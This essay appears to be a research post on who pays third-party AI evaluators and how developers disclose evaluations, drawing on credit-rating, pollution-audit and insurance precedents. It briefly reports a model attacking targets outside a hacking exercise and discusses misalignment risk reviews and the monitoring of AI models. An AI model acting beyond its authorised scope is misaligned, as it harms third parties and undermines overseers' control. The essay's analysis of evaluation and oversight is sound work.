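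### Would anyone notice a missed defect?

Even in accounting, mistakes take a long time to surface. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies announced corrections an average of 786 days after the start of the period they were correcting. AI models are replaced sooner than that. OpenAI released Astra about three months after SecureBio published its report on Astra's predecessor, Sol. If a defect in Sol took two years to emerge, few people would still use the model or remember who had tested it.

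The chance of discovery also depends on the type of test. Many people try to get past a popular model's refusals, so a weakness in its safeguards often becomes public within days. But the developer may have changed the safeguards since the evaluation, and the evaluator can reasonably say it tested a different version.

Mistakes about dangerous knowledge are much harder to notice. If SecureBio underestimated how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the public might learn of the mistake only if someone tried. Another evaluator could discover it earlier by getting better answers from the same model, but would need similar access and expertise. Misbehaviour inside a developer's own systems may leave evidence that only that developer can read.

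An evaluator's estimate of a rare risk is even harder to check. Suppose an evaluator says that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and more careful work would have shown that the chance was 5%. The year will pass without a catastrophe 95% of the time, and the evaluator will look right. If the same annual risk continued for three years, the chance of no catastrophe would still be about 86%.

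Readers may also be unable to tell a careless judgement from a sound one. METR used non-public material in its review of Anthropic's risk report, as assessors often must. Buck Shlegeris calls drawing public conclusions from private evidence "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. The practice lets the public learn something without exposing a developer's secrets, but outsiders can't repeat the reasoning to find errors.

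Evaluators rarely make claims strong enough to be proved wrong. Apollo warned readers not to rely on the low misbehaviour rates it reported for Astra. When the AI Security Institute ran different tests and saw the model attack targets outside an exercise, nobody could fairly blame Apollo. Such warnings are honest and useful, but because of them a single result rarely puts an evaluator's reputation at risk.

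### Have AI evaluators gained or lost standing?

There is no well-known case of an AI evaluator losing a client, a funder or much public respect because it missed a defect. This could mean that evaluators have made few serious mistakes, that nobody has found their mistakes, or that nobody thought to blame them.

One rater lost some credibility for being harsh. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on their safety practices, initially gave Google a poor score for security because it disclosed so little. According to Buck Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the scores less credible or usable. AI Lab Watch didn't need Google's permission to publish, so it had less to lose from the complaint than an evaluator that needed access to Google's next model.

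Evaluators that reported problems have not obviously lost access as a result. OpenAI had SecureBio test Astra despite SecureBio's critical results on Sol, and METR has close access to Anthropic despite criticising the company's risk report. These cases are encouraging but may not be typical, because outsiders wouldn't hear about an evaluator that softened its report to keep its access, or one that a developer quietly stopped inviting.

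METR is the clearest example of an evaluator whose standing has risen, judging by its fundraising and its following among investors. But investors mostly follow its task-length chart, and there is no public evidence that donors funded it for finding defects others missed. An evaluator that wanted fame might reasonably spend its next month on a striking chart instead of a second round of safeguard tests.

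### Too few evaluators to replace

The threat of losing future business makes an evaluator more careful only if its clients can go elsewhere. There are few evaluators, and even fewer for any one risk. A developer that lost confidence in SecureBio would need another team with virologists, suitable tests and enough staff to start within two weeks. It might decide to keep a familiar evaluator that had made one mistake rather than go without one.

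The shortage also protects evaluators that deliver bad news. Anthropic would struggle to replace METR with an equally respected but less critical organisation, and people would probably notice if it tried. In a field this small, evaluators, developers and funders talk to one another, so word of careless work could spread even if the public never learned the evaluator's name.

More competition would make careless evaluators easier to replace, and in Lizzeri's model it can also lead certifiers to reveal more. But developers could also drop strict evaluators more easily. Which effect is stronger depends largely on who chooses the evaluator.

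### Why nobody has measured the effect

To find out whether naming affects testing, researchers would need to know how thoroughly unnamed evaluators test, but their evaluations leave almost no public record. Even when the evaluator is named, the time spent testing is often unpublished. Developers also choose whom to name, so named evaluations might be more thorough because developers like to advertise their best ones.

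A developer could avoid both problems with an experiment. Before each of its next 30 evaluations, it could decide at random whether to name the evaluator and tell the evaluator the decision. It could then record how many hours the evaluator spent testing. It could also plant a few known defects in the test versions of its models and count how many the named and unnamed evaluators found.

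## Does it matter who pays the evaluator, and who else could?

In the worked example, a customer paying alone chose a testing effort of 0.025, while a developer that could charge more for a well-tested model chose 0.3. Making the developer pay is therefore an obvious remedy for free-riding. But the developer wants a good verdict, and an evaluator that wants more work from the developer has a reason to give one. Credit rating agencies took on the same conflict of interest in the early 1970s, when they began charging the issuers they rate, and economists still disagree about the results.

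### Why credit rating agencies began charging borrowers

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. American agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, which is a user-pays model. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that borrow by selling bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

Credit rating agencies may have switched from charging investors to charging issuers because of photocopiers. Once an investor could cheaply copy a friend's rating manual, fewer people needed to buy one. As Stahl and Strausz (2017) note in *Certification and Market Transparency*, the economist Lawrence White mentioned this explanation in a 2010 survey of the industry, but he also wrote that nobody had established the real reason.

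Fridson offered a rival explanation in 1999, arguing that the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 shocked the bond market and made issuers more willing to pay for proof that they were sound. White objected that the shock should have made investors more willing to pay as well. Stahl and Strausz partly support Fridson's argument. If agencies had to investigate more thoroughly after the shock, their costs rose, and in some conditions higher costs make charging the seller relatively more profitable.

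Regulation may also have mattered. American rules restricted banks' investment in poorly rated bonds, so an issuer that wanted their money needed a good rating.

Free-riding is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the switch. An AI evaluation on a public website is even easier to copy than a rating manual. An evaluator that wanted to charge its readers would have to withhold its findings from everyone else, including people the model might harm.

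### Ratings rose when borrowers paid

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have affected Moody's ratings too.

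The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring it larger fees.

Ratings paid for by issuers could be both higher and better at predicting default. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies charging investors. A teacher might likewise add five marks to every essay and still get better at telling good essays from bad ones. But the extra marks matter if there is a pass mark, and deciding whether to release an AI model requires a similar threshold.

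More recent evidence also points to a conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

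### Shopping for a favourable verdict

A company that pays its evaluator can usually choose it too. This allows evaluator shopping, in which the company chooses, or reports on, only the evaluator it expects to give the most favourable verdict. An evaluator that knows its clients shop around has a reason to be lenient.

A developer that shops among evaluators can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious defect, and each of three evaluators has an independent 50% chance of finding it. All three will find it only one time in eight, so a developer that hires all three and publishes just one report can publish a clean one seven times in eight, unless it has to disclose the reports it dropped.

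When an evaluator gets paid affects how tempted it is to be lenient. If a credit rating agency earns its fee only when the issuer uses its rating, it has a reason to promise a generous one. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, but issuers could still choose which agencies to approach.

Charging users doesn't guarantee an honest rating either. An investor who already owns a bond would like a high rating for it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that such preferences are likely to bias ratings when investors pay, although scrutiny from a company's more sophisticated investors can counteract this.

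*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more to distort them than who paid for them. If so, laws that require AI evaluations carry a similar risk, because developers will need a favourable report whether or not anybody trusts it.

### The case for making the seller pay

Stahl and Strausz argue that if certifiers are honest, buyers learn more when sellers pay for certification. In their model, the seller knows how good its product is and the buyer doesn't.

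For example, suppose half of all sellers could make a good product, which is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to make. The others can offer only a poor product, which is worth $20 and costs nothing to make. A buyer who can't tell the two products apart will pay at most the average value, $60, so nobody will make the good product.

If a certifier charges sellers slightly less than $30, every seller with a good product will buy a certificate and sell the product for $100. A seller with a poor product won't buy one and will sell the product for $20. Buyers then know the quality of every product, because only the poor ones lack a certificate.

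If only buyers can pay the certifier, a missing certificate just means that nobody has checked. A seller with a poor product can pretend to have a good one by charging a high price. If testing costs the certifier nothing, its most profitable fee in this example is $18.75. Sellers with good products then charge $70, sellers with poor products charge the same price 60% of the time, and buyers check about 71% of the products offered at that price.

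About 9% of the time, a buyer pays $70 for a poor product. In another 21% of cases, a check exposes the seller and no sale takes place. The certifier has no incentive to end the deception, because buyers who trusted every seller wouldn't pay for checks.

Stahl and Strausz note that charging sellers has a further advantage if buyers would otherwise share the results they had paid for, letting others free-ride.

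They deliberately leave out bribery and other pressure on the certifier, so they don't claim that seller-pays is always better. They conclude that switching to user-pays makes sense only if such pressure is significantly worse when sellers pay. Like Lizzeri's model, theirs fits AI imperfectly, because developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are. A developer without an evaluator may also have failed to find one.

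User-pays can also be the better system if a subsidy lets users pay less than the tests cost. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, received €3.5 million from the government on top of €39.5 million in sales in 2012. It used to order products from manufacturers, but found that they had manipulated the samples, so it now buys from shops. An AI evaluator can do the same once a model is on sale, but before release it has to test whatever version the developer supplies.

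### What worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing how evaluators are paid comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). That was much less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors were presumably making up some of the readings.

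Duflo and colleagues tested a different system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010, after randomly choosing about half of them for it.

| | Standard system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, without warning |
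| Pay in the second year | Whatever the plant agreed | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
| False reports that a plant met a limit | 29% | About 6% |

The standard audits had hidden a lot of pollution. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the law on particulates (tiny particles in smoke), but standard audits cited only 7% of them for it.

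Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest improvement. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The new system changed how existing auditors behaved. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and firms that did so reported more truthfully under the new one.

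Under Gujarat's standard system, the regulator could take away a dishonest auditor's licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules achieved little while plants chose and paid their auditors. Licensing schemes such as California's, which will approve evaluators but let developers pay them, may have the same problem.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new system as a single package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also accept a secret payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with checks.

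The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong.

AI is harder to check than pollution. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement at the same place and with the same method, usually within a couple of weeks. But two teams of biologists could reasonably disagree about how much a model would help someone make a virus.

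### Who pays AI evaluators now?

Developers do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators tend to appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help test. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies much of the funding. The paper includes only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other payments.

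Some evaluators avoid taking money from the developers they examine. METR refused payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, although it accepted free computing credits from OpenAI. Refusing a fee removes one reason to be lenient, but METR still needed OpenAI's help to do the work.

Donors fund much of the work that developers and users don't. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluations. Opponents can accuse the policy groups of lobbying for their sister organisations' income. He adds that evaluators have a reason to look for dramatic results, because a frightening new ability attracts more attention than a careful estimate of how often a model misbehaves.

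For-profit evaluators can face the same accusation. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved with Gray Swan while helping to draft SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill lost political support because of it.

Donations can also be too short-term. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines evaluation in Africa, found that project grants can pay for good individual studies but don't sustain an organisation that can monitor models as they change. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but apparently no computing capacity of its own.

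Evaluators depend on developers for access, whoever pays them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An evaluator with a generous donor could have the same fear, so changing who pays will not be enough if developers can still refuse access to evaluators they dislike.

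Evaluators have proposed some protections. According to Dave and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent work cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety staff have.

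### A fund that developers share

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in 2025 that leading developers pay into a common fund. Each would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at that time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the evaluators. It would also move evaluators to a different developer after a set period so that they didn't become too close to one company.

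Some people who worry about evaluator shopping support pooled funding. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic has also endorsed pooling.

Five developers paying $30 million each would raise $150 million a year. That is large for the field, about twice the funding commitments METR announced in August 2026. Evaluators could also plan ahead, because contributions would rise with investment.

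But a voluntary fund also has a free-riding problem. If one of those five developers left, it would save $30 million while the fund lost only a fifth of its income. If the fund went on testing the developer's models, the developer would lose almost nothing by leaving. If the fund stopped, the public would lose independent testing of a company that had just shown little interest in it.

Koivula and Tlaie's formula makes it harder for members to quietly pay less than their share, but it can't stop them from leaving. It might also miss companies that rent their computing power, since rent is normally an operating cost, not capital spending.

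The contributors might also share an interest in lenient testing. Koivula and Tlaie propose giving civil society a say in running the fund and creating a protected channel for evaluators to report interference. This could work if the contributors couldn't remove the fund's managers or cut their budget after a critical report. A developer's promise to give evaluators access would need similar protection, because the fund can pay a team of virologists but can't make a developer switch off its filters for them.

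### A compulsory levy, with evaluators assigned

A government could solve the membership problem by making every large developer pay. It could also assign the evaluators, as has reportedly been suggested in California. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Public vs Private Bodies* that an auditor chosen by the company it audits may have to be lenient to keep the work, while one chosen by a public body has more reason to do it well.

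In the worked example, a levy could fund the best level of testing without leaving the developer worse off than with no testing. The developer would pay $2.5 million for an evaluator that tested with an effort of 0.5. If customers could see the effort, the developer would recover $3 million through higher prices and gain $500,000. It would gain $900,000 with an effort of 0.3, so it would not choose 0.5 on its own. Raising the effort from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the customers' combined gain from $1.2 million to $2 million.

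Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, makes the most serious objection to reforms of this kind. He accepts that issuers shop for favourable ratings, but argues that ending the practice wouldn't by itself make ratings accurate. An assigned evaluator paid the same fee whatever it does no longer needs to please the developer, but has no new reason to work hard.

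Gujarat addressed this by checking auditors' work and paying more for accuracy. On the same scale, payment for a $1 million AI evaluation would range from about $780,000 for the least accurate evaluators to $1.17 million for the most accurate. To measure accuracy, the regulator could plant known defects in test versions of a model or ask a second team to repeat some of the tests. Either method could reveal an evaluator that had barely tested the model, but neither would work well for checking judgements about rare disasters.

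Evaluators are scarce, so a regulator might find only one or two candidates for some risks. Even then, assignment would stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator it disliked, and steady income from the levy might persuade more organisations to enter the field.

A legal requirement could also reduce cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. This is a good reason to let developers commission extra testing, but a weaker argument against a levy, because developers that would do the minimum under a law might do even less without it.

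### Testing by public bodies

Taxpayers could also fund evaluation. A public body doesn't need to sell its findings, so it loses no money when it publishes them and readers free-ride. Esposito and Zhang call for sustained public or quasi-public investment in evaluation to make up for private underinvestment.

Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing in nine areas, including aviation safety and cybersecurity for nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to be more involved where an accident could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, and auditors needed sensitive information. They therefore recommend that governments take part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave much of the rest to private evaluators under public supervision. However, the study describes what governments usually do and does not measure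 which arrangement works best.

The strongest objection is that governments may not be able to hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff. They also describe public bodies as relatively inflexible.

Governments can, however, pay others to do some of the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* considers contracts and grants as well as tests that governments develop themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can find problems others miss, such as Astra's attacks on targets outside its hacking exercises.

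Better testing is of little use if nobody acts on the results. In a separate part of the Gujarat project, the researchers arranged for retired officials to increase government inspections from about two to four per plant each year. The preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) show that the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. An AI testing body could have the same problem if neither it nor a regulator behind it has the power to delay a release.

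Public testing also moves some of the free-riding from companies to countries. When British taxpayers fund a test of an American model, people everywhere can benefit from it. Joint testing through the international network of AI safety institutes could spread the cost, but each government would still be tempted to let the others do more.

### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that governments should require developers to carry liability insurance for harm they cause to others. The insurer would either test the models or hire an evaluator. If the insurer missed a danger, it would have to pay the resulting claims, and if it exaggerated one, it might lose the client to a cheaper insurer. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could afford to pay claims, so it wouldn't need to judge the models itself.

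Weil wrote in July 2026 that California's SB 813 had failed, but it became law in September without the lawsuit protection he had criticised. His objection to letting developers choose and pay their evaluators still applies.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of a laboratory that fire insurers backed in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Its safety mark now appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this works because the people a product might hurt are usually its buyers, so they insist on safety. But a cyberattack by an AI model could hurt a company that had never bought anything from the developer.

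Insurers could also free-ride on one another. An insurer that paid for a thorough test and published it would help its competitors set their own prices. American car insurers deal with this by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars. An AI insurer could keep its test results secret instead, but then the public would learn nothing from them. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, which would inform the public but also help rivals copy them.

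Critics also doubt that insurers could price risks with so little history. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and that they can charge more when they have little evidence. To address the worry that AI changes too quickly, he proposes yearly policies, with a new assessment after any major change, such as an unusually large training run.

Extreme catastrophes are a harder problem. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any group of private insurers could pay. An insurer ignores losses beyond what it can be made to cover, so in the worked example, an insurer responsible for the first $100 million would choose an effort of 0.5 whether the worst outcome cost $200 million or $200 billion.

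Weil accepts this limit. He suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, with the government covering losses beyond that. He also argues that precautions such as better containment and monitoring, which prevent ordinary claims, would make catastrophes less likely too.

This is convincing for some risks but not others. Stronger barriers around a hacking test would help prevent small break-ins as well as large ones. But SecureBio's virology test measures a danger that might never produce an ordinary claim, so an insurer would have little reason to pay for it. Testing for the worst biological risks would probably still need money from taxpayers, donors or a levy.

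## Which ways of disclosing an evaluation reduce the problem?

A developer can change what it discloses in its next system card, whereas changing who pays for evaluations takes a law, a shared fund or a willing insurer. More disclosure won't usually stop free-riding, because it gives more information to people who haven't paid for the evaluation. But it can show them how much testing the named evaluator did, which also gives the evaluator a reason to be thorough. Developers could do this in at least six ways, most of which can be combined.

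### Put the scope, time and findings next to the name

A developer that names an evaluator could also publish which risks the evaluator examined, which version of the model it had and for how long, what it found, and what it couldn't conclude. In the worked example, testing effort rose from 0 to 0.3 when customers could see that effort instead of only the evaluator's name.

A disclosure that names the evaluator can still leave out a lot about the evaluation, as a METR review from October 2026 illustrates. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that argument. It would be true to describe the argument as "reviewed by METR",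 or to say "METR agrees that the risk was low", since that was METR's best guess.

But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

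An insurer about to cover Anthropic's models for a year needs to know why the evaluator judged the risk to be low. If safeguards kept it low, they might do the same for the next model, but if the models were simply too weak to pose much risk, the verdict could stop applying as soon as Anthropic releases a stronger one.

Jurkovic and colleagues also state that their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reader who knows this won't assume that METR tested the models for the review.

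A useful summary can be very short. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". This omits METR's reason, but it is far more informative than METR's name alone.

ISED, the Canadian ministry, wants evaluators to publish at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It also wants them to report statistical uncertainty. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

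*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Most of the results are ordinary capability scores, so reports on dangerous capabilities may be more or less complete.

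The main burden of disclosure is staff time. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators haven't widely adopted earlier documentation schemes, which asked them to fill in new forms by hand. Their tool takes most of its information from existing records and accepts incomplete entries. ISED adds that a very rigid format could encourage gaming. For instance, if readers judged evaluators by the number of days they spent, an evaluator could spend 20 days repeating an easy test.

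Readers must also decide how to treat information that a developer hasn't disclosed. Buck Shlegeris describes the dilemma for people who rate developers. If they make their best guess about the missing information, a developer with unusually bad news does better by hiding it. If they assume the worst, developers can dismiss the rating as uninformed. Requiring developers to disclose the most important items would avoid much of this problem.

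### Disclose payment, access and control over publication

An evaluator can be thorough and still have a reason to be kind. Terms disclosure lets readers judge how strong that reason is.

Disclosed terms are more useful when readers have a standard to compare them with. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, provided one in 2025. Dave and colleagues summarise this standard, AEF-1, which sets conditions on access, pay and conflicts of interest. It often calls for at least 20 days of testing, so a reader who knows it can tell that SecureBio's four days with Astra were short. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer can hire an evaluator that ignores it.

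METR's work in 2026 shows why the terms need stating each time, since its name appeared on evaluations done under very different conditions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside four developers. METR later began its top-tier arrangement with Anthropic, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covered only Anthropic's use of AI to speed up AI research.

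| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March | Internal models and non-public evidence at four developers | Approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, without editorial control |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
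| Automated R&D review, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| Employee-like access, announced in October | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |

The last row comes from a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic then became more open in them.

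METR's payment terms also need more than one word to describe, because "unpaid" would be accurate but a little misleading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that AI companies give METR free tokens (the units in which they meter the use of a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

Disclosing the terms of an evaluation takes very little effort and reveals no dangerous knowledge. But disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and readers still have to guess how much to discount the verdict. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. That is reassuring, though in general an evaluator that knows the developer has a veto may tone down its first draft, and a statement about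 redactions would not reveal this.

An evaluator also cannot disclose its terms in a review that the developer blocks. If Anthropic had used its veto in October, METR would have published neither the review nor its statement of terms.

### List every evaluator, including those the developer dropped

A developer could register each evaluator before testing begins, with the date and the risk to be tested. The entry would later link to the findings or show that they were unpublished. Readers could then see if a developer had engaged three evaluators but published the work of only one.

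The clearest argument for such a list comes from research on credit ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping, and Bias*, model a company that buys ratings one after another and chooses which to show investors. If investors know that a rating exists, the company has to publish it, because they would assume that a withheld rating was bad. If investors don't know how many ratings the company bought, it can leave out a poor one without attracting suspicion. The published ratings are then too favourable on average.

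Investors in this model know that companies hide poor ratings, so they pay less for the bonds. But they can't tell which companies have hidden a rating, so the ratings become less informative and some money goes to the wrong projects. Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that rules requiring disclosure could make society better off.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an AI model has a 10% chance of having a serious defect. Each evaluator has an independent 50% chance of finding the defect, never raises a false alarm, and works for a developer that will sell the model unrepaired.

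| What lies behind the clean report | Chance that the model is defective |
|---|---|
| The developer engaged one evaluator, which found nothing | 5.3% |
| The developer engaged three and published one clean report, whatever the others found | 8.9% |
| The developer engaged three, and none found anything | 1.4% |

Without a list, a reader can't tell these cases apart. An honest developer that hired three evaluators also loses out, because a sceptical reader may suspect it of hiding something.

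Credit rating agencies made a similar promise in a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general. They agreed to disclose the mortgage-backed deals that issuers submitted for a first look, so that investors could see when an issuer had consulted one agency and then gone to another. An AI developer could likewise ask an evaluator for an informal opinion and register the evaluation only if the opinion was good, so the list would have to include preliminary work.

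A complete list could discourage some useful testing. A developer might want a harsh evaluator to attack an early version of its model in private, and might not ask if it had to publish the name. It may also drop an evaluator for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff, that the list wouldn't show. A short explanation beside each entry would help more with this second problem than with the first.

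Contract terms can also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

### Report each evaluator's results separately, and keep a record of misses

When a developer reports that "external testers found no serious problems," three evaluators get equal credit even if one did nearly all the work. If the developer reports each evaluator's results separately, readers know whom to credit or blame. In the worked example, holding each of two evaluators responsible for the defects it missed raised the share of defects they found together from 41% to 51%.

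Separate results are also worth having because evaluators often disagree. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have used different settings, so this doesn't mean that half of the scores were wrong. But a reader with a single score would not have known that another tester could get a noticeably different one.

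A record of misses would show defects that people found after the evaluation. Each entry could state what the evaluator missed, whether the defect was within the scope of its test, and how the evaluator explains the miss. No such public record exists for AI evaluators. Evidence from accounting suggests that people would use one. After one company corrected its accounts, investors marked down the shares of other companies with the same audit partner. In Gujarat, checks for misses were part of the package that made pollution auditors more truthful.

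Someone independent would have to keep the record. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting regulator, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It also proposes that developers, donors, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality. Since these assessments would also be a public good, insurers might well wait for donors to pay.

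A simple count of misses would be unfair to SecureBio, which would collect more of them than an evaluator that tested only easy cases, just because it takes on harder work. It could also encourage needless warnings. The record should therefore include the number and type of tests, and count false alarms as well as misses.

Developers might also share less private information with assessors. Buck Shlegeris argues that they have more reason to withhold it when an assessment makes it easy to compare companies. He says METR deliberately made its Frontier Risk Report very hard to use for such comparisons. One compromise would be to publish how often each evaluator was wrong without ranking the developers, though readers could sometimes work out which model was involved.

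### Give the full report to qualified readers and a summary to everyone

Companies that store other people's data already use this design. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often several months, and lists the tests and any failures.

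SOC 2 reports are for readers who know enough to understand them, such as customers, prospective customers and their auditors. These readers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A company that wants a public report can commission a SOC 3, which gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests.

AI evaluators have begun to split their reports in a similar way. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies before publishing a shared one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a developer's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the unredacted report, and that the public receive a summary or a redacted copy.

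SOC 2 does little about free-riding because the company being examined normally pays for the report, and its customers read it without contributing. An evaluator would have to charge readers to make them share the cost.

Charging for the report would exclude some companies for no good reason. Suppose a test costs $1 million and its result is worth $4 million to 200 companies: $26,000 to each of 150 large companies and $2,000 to each of 50 small ones. At a price of $7,000, the large companies would pay a total of $1.05 million, enough to fund the test. The small companies would go without the report, although letting them read it would cost nothing. No single price would both cover the cost of the test and be low enough for the small companies to buy the report.

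Charging for the report would not stop two kinds of free-riding. People who never bought the report would still benefit from any repairs it led to, and buyers could pass their copies on, as investors may have done with rating manuals. Evaluators can mark each copy to discourage leaks, but a buyer can still tell a friend what the report concluded.

The bigger objection is that a model can also harm people who aren't customers. Someone whose hospital is hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack had no reason to buy a report on the model, and probably wouldn't have counted as a qualified reader. The public summary therefore has to include every serious finding, even if the method stays private. If the developer writes the summary, the evaluator has to be able to correct it.

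### Tell only the regulator the name, or publish it later

If a famous evaluator's name makes readers test less, a developer could withhold it from them. The regulator would still know the name, as the EU's AI Office normally does, and could refuse future work from a careless evaluator.

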